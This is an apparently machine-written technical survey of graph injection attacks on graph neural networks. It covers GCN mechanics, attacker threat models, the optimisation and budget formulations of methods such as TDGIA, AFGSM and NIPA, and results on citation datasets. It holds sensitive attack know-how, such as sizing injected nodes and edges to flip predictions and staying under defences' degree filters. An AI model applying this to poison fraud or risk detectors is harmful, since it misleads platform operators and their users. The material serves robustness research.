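# Graph injection attacks on graph neural networks: from statistical features to learned continuous embeddings

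## Graph neural networks and what an attacker can add to a graph

A graph injection attack adds new nodes to a network to make a graph neural network misclassify existing nodes. The attacker chooses the new nodes' contents and links them to existing nodes, but does not change the existing nodes or the links between them. Graph neural networks are machine-learning models for linked data, such as citation databases or social platforms. They are vulnerable to this attack because they classify each node partly from the contents of the nodes around it.

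### Papers, citations and features

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. Much of the research on these attacks uses a small citation network named Cora. It has 2,708 papers and 5,429 links, according to the dataset's description, *CORA*. Each paper belongs to one of seven topics, and the *Cora readme* (2012) lists neural networks, reinforcement learning and genetic algorithms among them.

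Each node also has a feature vector, a row of numbers that describes it. Cora's original features are a *bag of words*. A paper's vector has one entry for each of the 1,433 words in the dataset's dictionary, which is 1 if the word occurs in the paper and 0 if it does not. Most entries are 0, and anyone with the dictionary can turn the vector back into a list of words.

The other common kind of feature is a dense embedding, a shorter vector of real numbers that a language model produces from the text. Hu, Fey and colleagues (2020), in *Open Graph Benchmark*, built a larger network of computer science papers, ogbn-arxiv, in which each paper has 128 such numbers. They ran the word2vec model to get a vector for every word, then averaged the vectors of the words in the title and abstract. No single coordinate of the result has a plain meaning. (The word "embedding" can also mean a network's internal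 state for a node. In work on injection it usually means this input vector.)

The same graph can come with binary or continuous features. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of Cora with 302 continuous features in place of the 1,433 binary ones. With binary features, an attacker can only flip entries and has to search over combinations of words. If the features are continuous, the attacker can shift each entry slightly in whichever direction worsens the model's predictions most, so the standard gradient methods for attacking image classifiers carry over almost directly.

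Node classification is the task of predicting the labels of the unlabelled nodes in a partly labelled graph. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) gave their model the features and links of every paper in Cora, but topic labels for only 20 papers per topic, about 5% of the total. The model had to predict the topics of the other papers.

### How a prediction comes to depend on the neighbours

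Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network or GCN, is still a standard victim in attack papers. With two layers it is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W_0\right) W_1\right)$$

where:

- $X$ is the feature matrix, with one row per node.
- $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix. It starts from the adjacency matrix $A$, which has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself. With $\tilde{D}$ as the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $A + I$, the normalised matrix is $\hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$.
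- $W_0$ and $W_1$ are the weights that the network learns. With the 16 hidden units that Kipf and Welling used on Cora, $W_0$ has 1,433 rows and 16 columns, and $W_1$ has 16 rows and 7 columns.
- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
- Softmax turns each row of scores into probabilities that sum to one, so that a row of $Z$ holds one paper's probabilities for the seven topics.

Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the known labels. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces node $i$'s vector with a weighted sum of the vectors of the node and its neighbours, in which neighbour $j$ has weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. Here $d_i$ is the number of links that node $i$ has, counting the one to itself. The second layer repeats this on the first layer's results, so the prediction for a paper depends on papers up to two links away.

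Suppose a paper has two links, to papers that have three links each. In the first layer, its own features have a weight of 0.33 and each neighbour's have 0.29. An attacker then publishes a fake paper that cites only this one. The weights of the real paper and each real neighbour fall to 0.25, while the fake paper enters with a weight of 0.35. The fake paper, whose contents the attacker chose, is now the largest single contributor, at about a third of the total weight. If the real paper had started with 99 such links instead of two, the fake one's share would have been about 1.4%.

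In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, attacks did more damage to nodes with few links. The model was a graph attention network, a relative of the GCN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and the graph was a network of 659,574 papers. On target papers with about two links on average, the most damaging attack cut accuracy from 59.88% to 42.40%. On those with about 13 links, accuracy fell only from 75.76% to 75.03%.

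Treating citations as undirected edges also helps the attacker. A fake paper can cite real papers but cannot make them cite it. Kipf and Welling treated citations as undirected, as did Hu and colleagues in their baseline tests. With undirected edges, a fake paper only has to cite real papers for its features to reach them.

A model that ignored the links would be immune but much less accurate. When Kipf and Welling removed $\hat{A}$ from their model, accuracy on Cora fell from 81.5% to 55.1%. On ogbn-arxiv, which has 40 subject areas, Hu and colleagues measured 71.74% for a GCN and 55.50% for a network without the graph. The neighbours help because of *homophily*, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. Papers, for example, mostly cite papers on their own subject. The gap was smaller on Pubmed, another citation network, where Kipf and Welling measured 79.0% with $\hat{A}$ and 71.4% without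 it.

*TDGIA* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves a lemma about adding nodes to a graph. Suppose that a model's output does not depend on how the nodes are numbered, and that changing the edges alone can change its prediction for some node. Then there is a graph on which adding nodes changes a prediction. This can be shown by joining two graphs at a node that gets a different label in each. The node's label in the combined graph can match at most one of the two original labels, so it changes when the other graph is extended to the combined one, which only adds nodes and edges. The lemma covers practically every graph neural network, but it doesn't limit how many nodes the attacker needs. When the number of new nodes and the number of edges on each are capped, experiments are needed to find out how much damage is possible.

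### Changing old records or adding new ones

The first attacks on these models altered the graph itself. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, which changes the features of existing nodes and adds or removes edges between them. Attacks of this kind are called *graph modification attacks*. An injection attacker has fewer options because it cannot change the target's own words or its real citations.

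Injecting new nodes is often a more plausible attack than modifying existing ones. *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that changing a stranger's links on a social network requires access to the stranger's account, while anyone can register a new one. Zou and colleagues argued similarly that a paper's references are practically fixed after publication, but an attacker can "publish" fake papers. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) states more generally that injection is feasible wherever an adversary can create new entities but cannot rewrite historical records.

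The argument is sound, but it concerns only access, and none of these papers tests it on a live platform. It also supports the assumption that an attacker can add a node better than the assumption that they can choose its features. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Intruding with Words*, object that an attacker uploads a paper, not a vector, and that the defender decides how to turn the text into numbers. Attackers can't always add links at will either, because although a citation needs nobody's consent, a connection on some platforms does.

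### What the attacker knows, and when the attack comes

Attack papers describe their assumptions in a shared vocabulary that they do not always use in the same way.

In an *evasion* attack, the attacker injects nodes after the model has been trained, when it is making predictions. In a *poisoning* attack, the injected nodes are already in the graph on which the model trains. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran the same modification attacks both ways. With one change allowed per target on Cora, each of six published attacks did somewhat better under poisoning. The attacks made a GCN misclassify 26% to 32% of the targets under evasion and 29% to 33% under poisoning.

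Researchers disagree about whether poisoning or evasion is more realistic. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, favour poisoning, because in many graph tasks the nodes to be classified are present during training. Zheng and colleagues favour evasion, because most models an attacker might target are already deployed. They add that poisoning papers often require the corrupted graph to look like the original, even though a defender who had the original for comparison could simply train on it. The answer probably depends on how the operator retrains the model. A fraud detector retrained every night on live data will eventually train on the fake accounts.

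Settings also differ in when the model is given the nodes it must classify. In a *transductive* setting, these nodes are in the graph during training, without their labels, as in Kipf and Welling's experiments. In an *inductive* setting, they are added after training. This matters for injection because a defender in a transductive setting can memorise which nodes are genuine and treat any new node as suspect. Zheng and colleagues raised this as a flaw in KDD Cup 2020, a public competition in injection attacks, and made their own benchmark inductive.

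"Targeted" has two meanings. Dai and colleagues call an attack targeted if it is meant to affect particular nodes, and untargeted if it is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues call an attack targeted if it forces a label the attacker chose, and non-targeted if any wrong label will do. Lan and Yuan follow the second usage, so their attack on one chosen node counts as untargeted. The term "target node" is less ambiguous and means any existing node that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. An untargeted attack in the first sense does not require poisoning, although Dai and colleagues argue that it does because evasion leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Zou and colleagues lowered accuracy across a whole set of test nodes without changing any parameters.

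A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the victim model, including its parameters, while a *black-box* attacker does not know the parameters. Papers differ on what else a black-box attacker may have. *Gray-box* usually means the attacker has the model's training data but not the model. The table of attacks in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) lists TDGIA as gray-box, although Zou and colleagues, who designed it, call their setting black-box. The attacker in *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) is among the most restricted, with true labels only for a small part of the test set.

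| Work | Name of the setting | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Black-box | The graph, with training and validation labels |
| Zheng and colleagues | Black-box | The graph, all labels but those of the test nodes, and a limited number of queries to the victim |
| Ngo and colleagues | Gray-box | The training data and labels |
| Lan and Yuan | Black-box | A limited number of queries that return prediction scores |
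| *Navigating the Black Box* | Strict black-box | Labels for a small subset of test nodes |

So a success rate "in the black-box setting" means little until one knows which row it belongs to.

Most attackers without access to the victim model train a substitute, called a *surrogate model*. In the procedure that Zou and colleagues describe, the attacker trains the surrogate on the available data, designs the injected nodes to fool it, and then adds the same nodes to the victim's input graph. The attack *transfers* if it also fools the victim. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review, reports that Nettack often transfers. But Dai and colleagues warn that transfer weakens when the two models' architectures differ a lot, and Lan and Yuan query the victim directly for that reason.

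Details of the test can matter as much as these broad settings. In more than 453,000 experiments on modification attacks, Ngo and colleagues found that the choice of target nodes and the way the victim model was trained could completely distort an attack's apparent strength. The choice of targets should also matter for injection attacks, because one new neighbour has little effect on a paper that already has a hundred links.

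### The order in which the methods appeared

Wang and colleagues published the first fake-node attack in October 2018, a few months after Nettack, and gave the new nodes binary features. Dai and colleagues credit the idea to a later method, NIPA, which appeared at a conference in 2020 and used reinforcement learning to poison the training graph. AFGSM, from the same year, also used binary features but found them faster by simplifying the surrogate model.

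Lei and colleagues group this early work by how each method sets the features of injected nodes. Some methods based them on the statistics of real nodes' features, which made the injected nodes harder to notice but the attacks weaker, while others optimised the features for damage. Both approaches continued for several years. KDD Cup 2020 moved the second group from binary to continuous features, and in 2021 TDGIA introduced a more systematic way to choose both edges and features. In 2022, HAO added a term that keeps injected nodes similar to their neighbours, because defences had begun to check for nodes that differed from theirs. In 2024, Lei and colleagues began to inject text.

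Among later attacks, *Navigating the Black Box* uses language models to write the injected text. *JANUS* (2025) tries to avoid detection by matching the patterns of the whole graph as well as the target's surroundings. *PEANUT* (2026) needs no surrogate model but does need access to the node embeddings. Lan and Yuan's method, from July 2026, uses reinforcement learning to choose features and edges together. Limited to one new node with a single edge per target, it reached a misclassification rate of nearly 94% on Pubmed.

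## The attack as an optimisation problem: adjacency blocks, budgets and degree limits

Most papers write the injected nodes' links and features as blocks of enlarged adjacency and feature matrices. The attack is then a search for the blocks that make the model misclassify as many target nodes as possible, within limits on how much the attacker may add.

### The enlarged graph

Take a graph of $N$ nodes with adjacency matrix $A$ and feature matrix $X$, to which the attacker adds $N_I$ nodes. In nearly the notation of Zou and colleagues, the new matrices are

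$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & V \\ V^\top & A_I \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_I \end{bmatrix}$$

where:

- $A$ and $X$ hold the original edges and features. They stay fixed.
- $V$ has a row for each original node and a column for each injected one, with a 1 wherever the attacker links the two. $V^\top$ repeats the same edges, because an undirected edge appears twice in an adjacency matrix.
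- $A_I$ holds the edges between injected nodes.
- $X_I$ has one row of features for each injected node.

Even in a small attack, the attacker has many entries to set. If the attacker adds 27 nodes to Cora, 1% of its node count, $V$ has 73,116 entries, $A_I$ can hold up to 351 edges, and $X_I$ has 38,691 entries with the original binary features.

New edges lower the weight of a target's real neighbours in a GCN even though $A$ stays fixed, and they can do damage even when the injected nodes have all-zero features, as they do by default in *PEANUT*. In a simplified GCN with two layers and no ReLU, and with the old edge weights held constant, the outputs of the real nodes change by $VV^\top X\Theta$, where $V$ now holds edge weights and $\Theta$ is the model's weight matrix. The entry of $VV^\top$ for two real nodes is non-zero when some injected node links to both, so an injected node with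 no features of its own can still pass one real node's features to another.

Some papers leave $A_I$ empty. *PEANUT* does so to limit the number of new edges. Lan and Yuan do so to make the attack harder to notice, although with one injected node per target there is nothing to connect. Zou and colleagues include the block in their definition, but their algorithm starts it at zero and connects injected nodes only to nodes in $V$.

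Two earlier methods allow edges between injected nodes: NIPA, from *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019), and AFGSM, from *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2020). Such an edge uses part of the edge budget without connecting to a target. In a two-layer network it can still let a second injected node influence the target, so leaving $A_I$ empty sacrifices some attack strength, though probably not much.

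### Which models injection can change

Zou and colleagues call a model *GIA-attackable* (GIA is short for graph injection attack) if adding nodes to some graph can change the model's prediction for a node already in it. Formally, there must be two graphs $G_1$ and $G_2$ such that the model labels some node $i$ differently in each and $G_1$ is an induced subgraph of $G_2$, meaning that it consists of some of $G_2$'s nodes and all the edges between them. In terms of blocks, $G_1$ is $(A, X)$ and $G_2$ is $(A', X')$.

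Their Lemma 4.1 covers any model that is *permutation invariant*, meaning that renumbering the nodes only renumbers the predictions, and whose predictions depend on the edges. Its proof takes two graphs with the same nodes and features but different edges, and joins them at a node $i$ whose label differs between them. The joined graph has the adjacency matrix

$$A^* = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & b_1^\top & b_2^\top \\ b_1 & S_1 & 0 \\ b_2 & 0 & S_2 \end{bmatrix}$$

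where $b_1$ holds the links of $i$ in the first graph and $S_1$ the links among the other $N-1$ nodes, while $b_2$ and $S_2$ hold the same for the second. Each original graph is an induced subgraph of this one, so if adding nodes could never change a label, node $i$ would need both labels at once. Permutation invariance matters because the second graph's nodes have different numbers in $A^*$.

The injected nodes in this proof are copies of real ones, so their features would pass any check on individual nodes. But the proof injects $N-1$ of them, which on Cora is 2,707 nodes and nearly doubles the size of the graph. The proof also does not establish which of the two original graphs is vulnerable.

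A model that ignores every edge can still be vulnerable to injected nodes. For example, if it rescales each feature by its average over all nodes, an injected node can change that average and so shift the other nodes' inputs.

### What the attacker minimises

With limits on the injection, the problem becomes

$$\min_{V,\,A_I,\,X_I} \; \bigl|\{\, i \in T : M(A', X')_i = y_i \,\}\bigr|$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad N_I \le b, \qquad \deg(v) \le d, \qquad x_{\min} \le (X_I)_{vk} \le x_{\max}$$

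for every injected node $v$ and feature $k$. Here $T$ is the set of target nodes, $M(A', X')_i$ is the label that the model gives to node $i$, and $y_i$ is the correct label. The quantity to minimise is the number of targets that the model still gets right. The node budget is $b$, the degree budget is $d$, and the last condition is the feature range. Lei and colleagues use this form, with accuracy in place of the count, to describe the attacks on continuous features that followed KDD Cup 2020.

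Zou and colleagues set $b = 500$ and $d = 100$ on the KDD Cup network, which has 50,000 target papers. That allows 50,000 new edges, or one per target on average. They stopped at 88 edges per node because most of the defences entered in the competition filtered out nodes with close to 100 edges, so using the whole degree budget can make a node conspicuous.

The attacker usually does not know the targets' correct labels. Zou and colleagues use their surrogate model's predicted labels instead, and Sun and colleagues also allow labels predicted by a model trained on the clean graph. If a predicted label is wrong, pushing the victim away from it may correct a mistake.

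The count of errors changes only when a prediction flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives a search little guidance. If a change to the injected features lowers the probability of a paper's correct topic from 0.9 to 0.8, the model still gets the paper right and the count stays the same. Attackers therefore optimise a *surrogate loss*, which changes smoothly with the model's probabilities or scores. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. In this example it rises from 0.105 to 0.223, and its gradient shows which features to change further. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) typically minimises the negative of the training loss. The practice is still standard. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*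 (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026), for example, states an attack on payment networks as a count of errors and then optimises a differentiable loss.

A black-box attacker has to compute this gradient on a surrogate model, so the calculation uses substitutes for both the count of flipped predictions and the victim model. Even a search that optimises the substitute objective well may flip few of the surrogate's predictions, and those same predictions may not flip on the victim.

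The choice of loss matters most when many targets share one budget. In a problem with two classes, lowering the correct class's probability $p$ from 0.55 to 0.45 flips the prediction but raises the cross-entropy by only 0.20, while lowering $p$ from 0.10 to 0.01 raises it by 2.30 on a node that the model already misclassifies. When Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) attacked the edges of Pubmed with cross-entropy in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, much of the budget went to nodes that were already misclassified. They instead used the hyperbolic tangent of the gap between the highest score among the wrong classes and the score of the correct class. This loss flattens out for nodes classified rightly or wrongly by a wide margin, so the search concentrates on nodes near the boundary. They report that their new losses can double the strength of an attack. They tested modification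 attacks, but an injection attack with 500 nodes and 50,000 targets has the same problem.

The first fake-node attack has this fault in a stronger form, at least as printed. Wang, Cheng and colleagues score each target by the gap between the model's highest score for any label and its score for the correct one. For a correctly classified node, these scores are equal, so the gap is zero and stays zero under small changes. Only misclassified nodes therefore contribute to the gradient. Wang, Luo and colleagues remove the problem by leaving the correct label out of the maximum.

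In a poisoning attack, the model's weights depend on the injected nodes too, so the attacker faces two nested problems:

$$\min_{V,\,A_I,\,X_I} L_{\text{atk}}\bigl(f_{\theta^*}(A', X')\bigr) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}\bigl(f_\theta(A', X')\bigr)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. In principle, evaluating each candidate injection requires training a new model. Wang, Luo and colleagues use a linear surrogate to approximate the solution with less computation. Sun and colleagues also let the attacker choose the labels of the injected nodes, since these can enter the training data as well.

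### How papers set the limits

Papers define the blocks much more consistently than the limits. In the table, $\|\cdot\|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries in a matrix, and each block has the same letter throughout.

| Method | Source | Limit on nodes and edges | Limit on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-node attack | Wang, Cheng and colleagues | $\|V\|_0 + \|A_I\|_0 + \|X_I\|_0 \le T$, where $T$ is a single total | Part of the same total |
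| NIPA | Sun and colleagues | $rN$ nodes, and at most $rN$ times the average degree in edges | No formal limit |
| AFGSM | Wang, Luo and colleagues | $\|V\|_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|A_I\|_0 \le \Delta_e$ | Only pairs of words found together in a real node, and an average number of words |
| TDGIA | Zou and colleagues | At most $b$ nodes, with at most $d$ edges each | $\|X_I\| \le \Delta_F$, a limit on the norm |
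| HAO | Chen and colleagues | At most $b$ nodes, with 1 to $d$ edges each | Every entry between the smallest and largest entries of $X$ |
| Text-level attacks | Lei and colleagues | At most $b$ nodes, with at most $d$ edges each | None on the embedding |
| *PEANUT* | *PEANUT* | $\|V\|_F^2 \le \Delta^2$, the sum of squared edge weights | All zero by default |
| Reinforcement learning, 2026 | Lan and Yuan | At most $B_n$ nodes, with at most $B_e$ edges each | At most $B_x$ non-zero entries in total |

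AFGSM's limit includes a factor of one half because each edge between injected nodes appears twice in $A_I$. *PEANUT*'s limit equals the number of new edges if every weight is 0 or 1, but its attack also uses fractional weights. *Navigating the Black Box* uses the same two limits as Lei and colleagues and likewise sets no feature range.

These rules permit attacks of very different sizes. In the smallest setting of Sun and colleagues, on a citation network of 2,810 papers and 7,981 links, 28 injected nodes share about 160 edges, which gives them the same average degree as the real papers, 5.7. In the KDD Cup network, the average paper has fewer than nine links, but Zou and colleagues allow each of their 500 injected nodes up to 100. Under NIPA's rule, those nodes would share about 4,400 edges instead of up to 50,000. The accuracy drops reported in the two papers are therefore not comparable.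 A limit on total edges also lets the attacker give most of them to a single injected node, which a degree budget prevents.

The fake-node attack has a single budget for words and edges, so using more of it on one leaves less for the other. AFGSM gives them separate budgets and adds two rules about words. Nettack, the modification attack from 2018, compared new words with those already on a node, but an injected node starts with none. One of AFGSM's rules therefore requires that any two words on an injected node also occur together on some real node. The rule covers only pairs, so an attacker could still combine three words that no real node contains together.

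With continuous features, the limit is usually a range. TDGIA defines the limit as a norm, but in their experiments Zou and colleagues kept each injected value between −1 and 1 on the KDD Cup network, where real values run from −1.74 to 1.63. Chen and colleagues use the minimum and maximum of the whole feature matrix. Because the same two numbers bound every coordinate, an injected node may have a value that no real node has in that position, or extreme values in all positions at once.

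Lei and colleagues object that such a box is far too large for embeddings from language models, which typically have length 1. If an embedding has 768 coordinates and the box allows values up to 0.2, the vector at the box's corner has a length of about 5.5, which no text would produce.

Chen and colleagues doubt that numerical limits of this kind can define an unnoticeable attack. A small enough change to every pixel of an image is invisible to people, but graphs have no equivalent standard. Shuffling the features among the nodes, for example, leaves every degree the same but completely changes what the graph means. An attack can also meet all its budgets while making medical papers cite linguistics papers, so they add a term for similarity between neighbours.

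### How the limits trade off against each other

A small example makes the link between the feature range and the node budget concrete. A target and its two neighbours each have one feature, with the value +1. The model averages the target with its neighbours and changes the target's class if the mean is negative. With $k$ injected neighbours, each of value $-c$, the mean is

$$\frac{3 - ck}{3 + k}$$

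which is negative when $ck$ is greater than 3.

| Lowest value allowed | Injected nodes | Mean | Class flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.25 | No |
| −2 | 2 | −0.20 | Yes |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | No |
| −1 | 4 | −0.14 | Yes |

Halving the allowed range of feature values doubles the number of nodes the attacker needs. Without any limit on the values, a single node of value −3.1 would be enough, and one of value −101 would be enough against a target with 99 such neighbours. A node budget therefore does little to constrain the attacker unless feature values are also limited. The attacker also needs more nodes when the target has a higher degree, for example seven nodes of value −2 if it has 12 real neighbours instead of two.

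When the model takes a plain mean, an injected node loses nothing by linking to many targets. Two nodes of value −2 with 100 edges each could flip 100 targets like the one above. In a GCN, the weight of the edge between a target $t$ and an injected node $v$ is $1/\sqrt{(\deg(t) + 1)(\deg(v) + 1)}$, with the links from each node to itself as the added ones. For a target of degree 3, including its link to the injected node, the weight falls as the injected node spreads its edges:

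| Degree of injected node | Weight at each target | Total weight over all its targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.158 | 1.42 |
| 24 | 0.100 | 2.40 |
| 99 | 0.050 | 4.95 |

The total influence grows, but each target receives less of it, and a target's prediction flips only if that target's share is large enough. If the target's two real neighbours also have degree 3, then after the injection they and the target each have a weight of 0.25, or 0.75 together. To outweigh them in a single layer, an injected node with one edge must have a value below −2.12, while one with 99 edges must have a value below −15.

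If the range stops at −2, the attacker needs two injected nodes with one edge each, or seven with 99 edges each. For 99 separate such targets, the first approach takes 198 nodes and 198 edges, while the second takes seven nodes and 693 edges. An attacker with few nodes and a generous degree budget, as in TDGIA's experiments, should therefore connect each node to many targets. An attacker with a tight limit on total edges, as in NIPA or AFGSM, should connect each node to few. Real models have more layers and features, which changes the numbers, but the trade-off between nodes and edges remains wherever a model divides by the injected node's degree.

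### Flipping entries and following gradients

With binary features, everything the attacker chooses is discrete, the edges as well as the words. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025), an injection attack on graph models that use language models, counts the possibilities. If each of $r$ injected nodes has $d$ edges and picks its features from a list of $F$ candidates, there are

$$\binom{N}{d}^{r} \times F^{\,r}$$

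possible attacks. On Cora, a single node with five edges can connect in about $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ ways. Its 1,433 binary features allow about $10^{431}$ combinations, so an exhaustive search is out of the question.

Since these entries cannot change by small amounts, Wang, Cheng and colleagues search greedily. They compute the gradient with respect to every entry, flip the most promising one from 0 to 1, and repeat. This needs far fewer evaluations than trying every combination, but a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so it only approximates the effect of a flip. A greedy search can also miss two words that do damage only together.

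Another option is to treat the discrete entries as continuous during optimisation. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) does this for changes to existing edges. It lets each yes-or-no choice take any value between 0 and 1, optimises those values, and then uses them as probabilities to sample sets of edges. Heijmans and colleagues adapted the idea to payments in 2026. They draw several rewired networks and keep the one on which the detector performs worst. The solution can lose quality when it is converted back to whole edges, because the best fractional solution may not be close to a good binary one.

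Lan and Yuan relax binary features in a similar way. They formally limit the number of non-zero features, but in training they penalise the sum of the feature values, which has a usable gradient.

Continuous features need no such detour. The attacker can use *projected gradient descent*, or PGD, which alternates between a step that lowers the attack loss and a correction that brings the features back within the limits:

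$$X_I^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{D}\!\left( X_I^{(t)} - \eta \, \nabla_{X_I} L_{\text{atk}} \right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $D$ is the set of allowed features, and $\Pi_D$ replaces a point outside $D$ with the nearest point inside it. If $D$ limits each feature to a range, the projection sets any value outside the range to the nearest limit. For example, with a range of −1 to 1, a step that would take a feature from −0.9 to −1.2 leaves it at −1. When Lei and colleagues needed embeddings of length 1, they projected onto the unit sphere by dividing each vector by its length.

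Each step of PGD can adjust every injected feature, which for 500 nodes with 100 features each means 50,000 numbers, whereas a greedy step on binary features flips a single entry. PGD is still not guaranteed to find the strongest attack, because the loss of a neural network has many local optima. The model's accuracy after a PGD attack is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy under the best attack within the same budget.

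PGD on the features also doesn't determine the edges. In a GCN, a node without edges sends nothing to the targets, so the gradient with respect to $X_I$ is zero while $V$ and $A_I$ are empty. The attacker has to place some edges before PGD can improve the features. Zou and colleagues choose the edges first and then optimise the features, while Chen and colleagues propose alternating between the two, because the best choice of each depends on the other.

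## NIPA and GANI: features copied from the statistics of real nodes

NIPA (2019) and GANI (2022) are poisoning attacks meant to lower a model's accuracy across the whole graph. Both compute an injected node's features from averages over real nodes, so that it will look ordinary, and search mainly over its edges, without optimising its features.

### How NIPA builds an attack

NIPA adds one edge at a time and is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program (the *agent*) learns from rewards which actions work best in the long run. Sun and colleagues described it in 2019 and revised the description for a 2020 conference paper, *Non-target-specific Node Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*.

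At each step the agent sees a *state*, which consists of the graph as poisoned so far and the current labels of the injected nodes. A graph neural network turns every node into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the graph. The agent then takes an action in three parts:

1. It picks an injected node.
2. It picks any other node, real or injected, and joins the two.
3. It sets the label of the injected node from step 1.

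Because these labels enter the training data, a fake account labelled "low risk" and linked to risky users could teach a payment platform's risk model a false association.

Scoring every complete action would take $|V_A| \times |V'| \times |L|$ evaluations per step, where $V_A$ is the set of injected nodes, $V'$ the set of all nodes and $L$ the set of labels. Choosing the injected node, its neighbour and a label one after another takes only $|V_A| + |V'| + |L|$. For example, Cora-ML, a citation network with 2,810 papers and seven topics, has 3,091 nodes after an attacker adds 10%. Choosing in sequence reduces the evaluations per step from 281 × 3,091 × 7, or about 6.1 million, to 3,379. However, the agent must commit to an injected node before comparing any neighbours for it.

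Each part of the action has its own network, which estimates a *Q-value*, the total reward to expect after a choice:

$$Q^{(1)}(s, a^{(1)}), \qquad Q^{(2)}(s, a^{(1)}, a^{(2)}), \qquad Q^{(3)}(s, a^{(1)}, a^{(3)})$$

Here $s$ is the state, and $a^{(1)}$, $a^{(2)}$ and $a^{(3)}$ are the injected node, its new neighbour and its label. The label network does not use the neighbour because the label belongs to the injected node alone. Training moves each estimate towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, the immediate reward $r$ plus the best Q-value in the next state $s'$, discounted by $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent usually makes the choice with the highest Q-value, but sometimes picks at random to explore.

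The reward is +1 if the step increases the number of errors made by the attacker's surrogate model, and −1 otherwise. Sun and colleagues count these errors on a validation set in the 2019 version and on the training set in the 2020 version. They don't use accuracy itself as the reward because it hardly changes from one edge to the next. The binary reward ignores the size of the change, so an edge that causes 20 errors gets the same reward as an edge that causes one, and an edge with no effect gets the same penalty as one that reduces errors.

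NIPA's reward also requires the attacker to retrain the surrogate after adding each edge. With 10% injected nodes on Cora-ML, one run of the attack takes about 1,600 trainings, and the agent needs many runs to learn. Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022) say in *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs* that NIPA takes too much computation for large graphs.

### Does noise around the mean look like a real node?

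NIPA's features involve no learning. Each injected node $v$ gets

$$x_v = \bar{X} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the mean feature vector of the real nodes and $\varepsilon$ adds independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 to every entry. The 2020 version uses the same recipe. In both, the mean covers all real nodes and not only those with the assigned label, so changing an injected node's label does not change its features. The 2020 version adds that an attacker could optimise the features, and leaves this to future work.

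Sun and colleagues chose the recipe to make injected nodes similar to real ones, but on sparse binary data it does the opposite. Take a dictionary of 1,000 words with 20 words per paper, proportions that Ju, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks*, call common, and suppose that every word is equally frequent. The typical vectors are then:

| Vector | Length | Non-zero entries | Negative entries |
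|---|---|---|---|
| A real paper | 4.5 | 20 | 0 |
| The mean alone | 0.6 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The mean plus noise of variance 1 (NIPA) | 31.6 | 1,000 | About 490 |
| The mean plus noise with the real standard deviation | 4.5 | 1,000 | About 440 |

NIPA's vector has about seven times the norm of a real one, and nearly half its entries are negative in a dataset where every real entry is 0 or 1, so a single line of code would detect it. Matching the noise to the real standard deviation, as *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) does for its random baseline, corrects the norm but still produces fractions and negative numbers. Using the mean without noise also fails, because it produces fractions such as 0.02, whereas a real entry records only whether a paper contains a word.

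In *GANI*, Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022) likewise object that the noise may dominate the features when real vectors are sparse. The noise also increases the norm of the injected nodes' feature vectors, so they contribute more to their neighbours' sums in a GCN. NIPA's features are therefore conspicuous but not optimised for damage, although their size alone may do some.

### How much damage NIPA did

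Sun and colleagues trained a GCN on three citation networks, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. The injected nodes had the same average degree as the real ones. With 10% injected nodes, the test accuracies in per cent were:

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| Random edges | 71.5 | 75.6 | 77.0 |
| Edges mostly to well-connected nodes | 68.1 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
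| Edges chosen by gradient | 66.9 | 76.2 | 75.5 |
| NIPA with random labels | 63.0 | 72.1 | 70.4 |
| NIPA | 62.0 | 69.8 | 69.0 |

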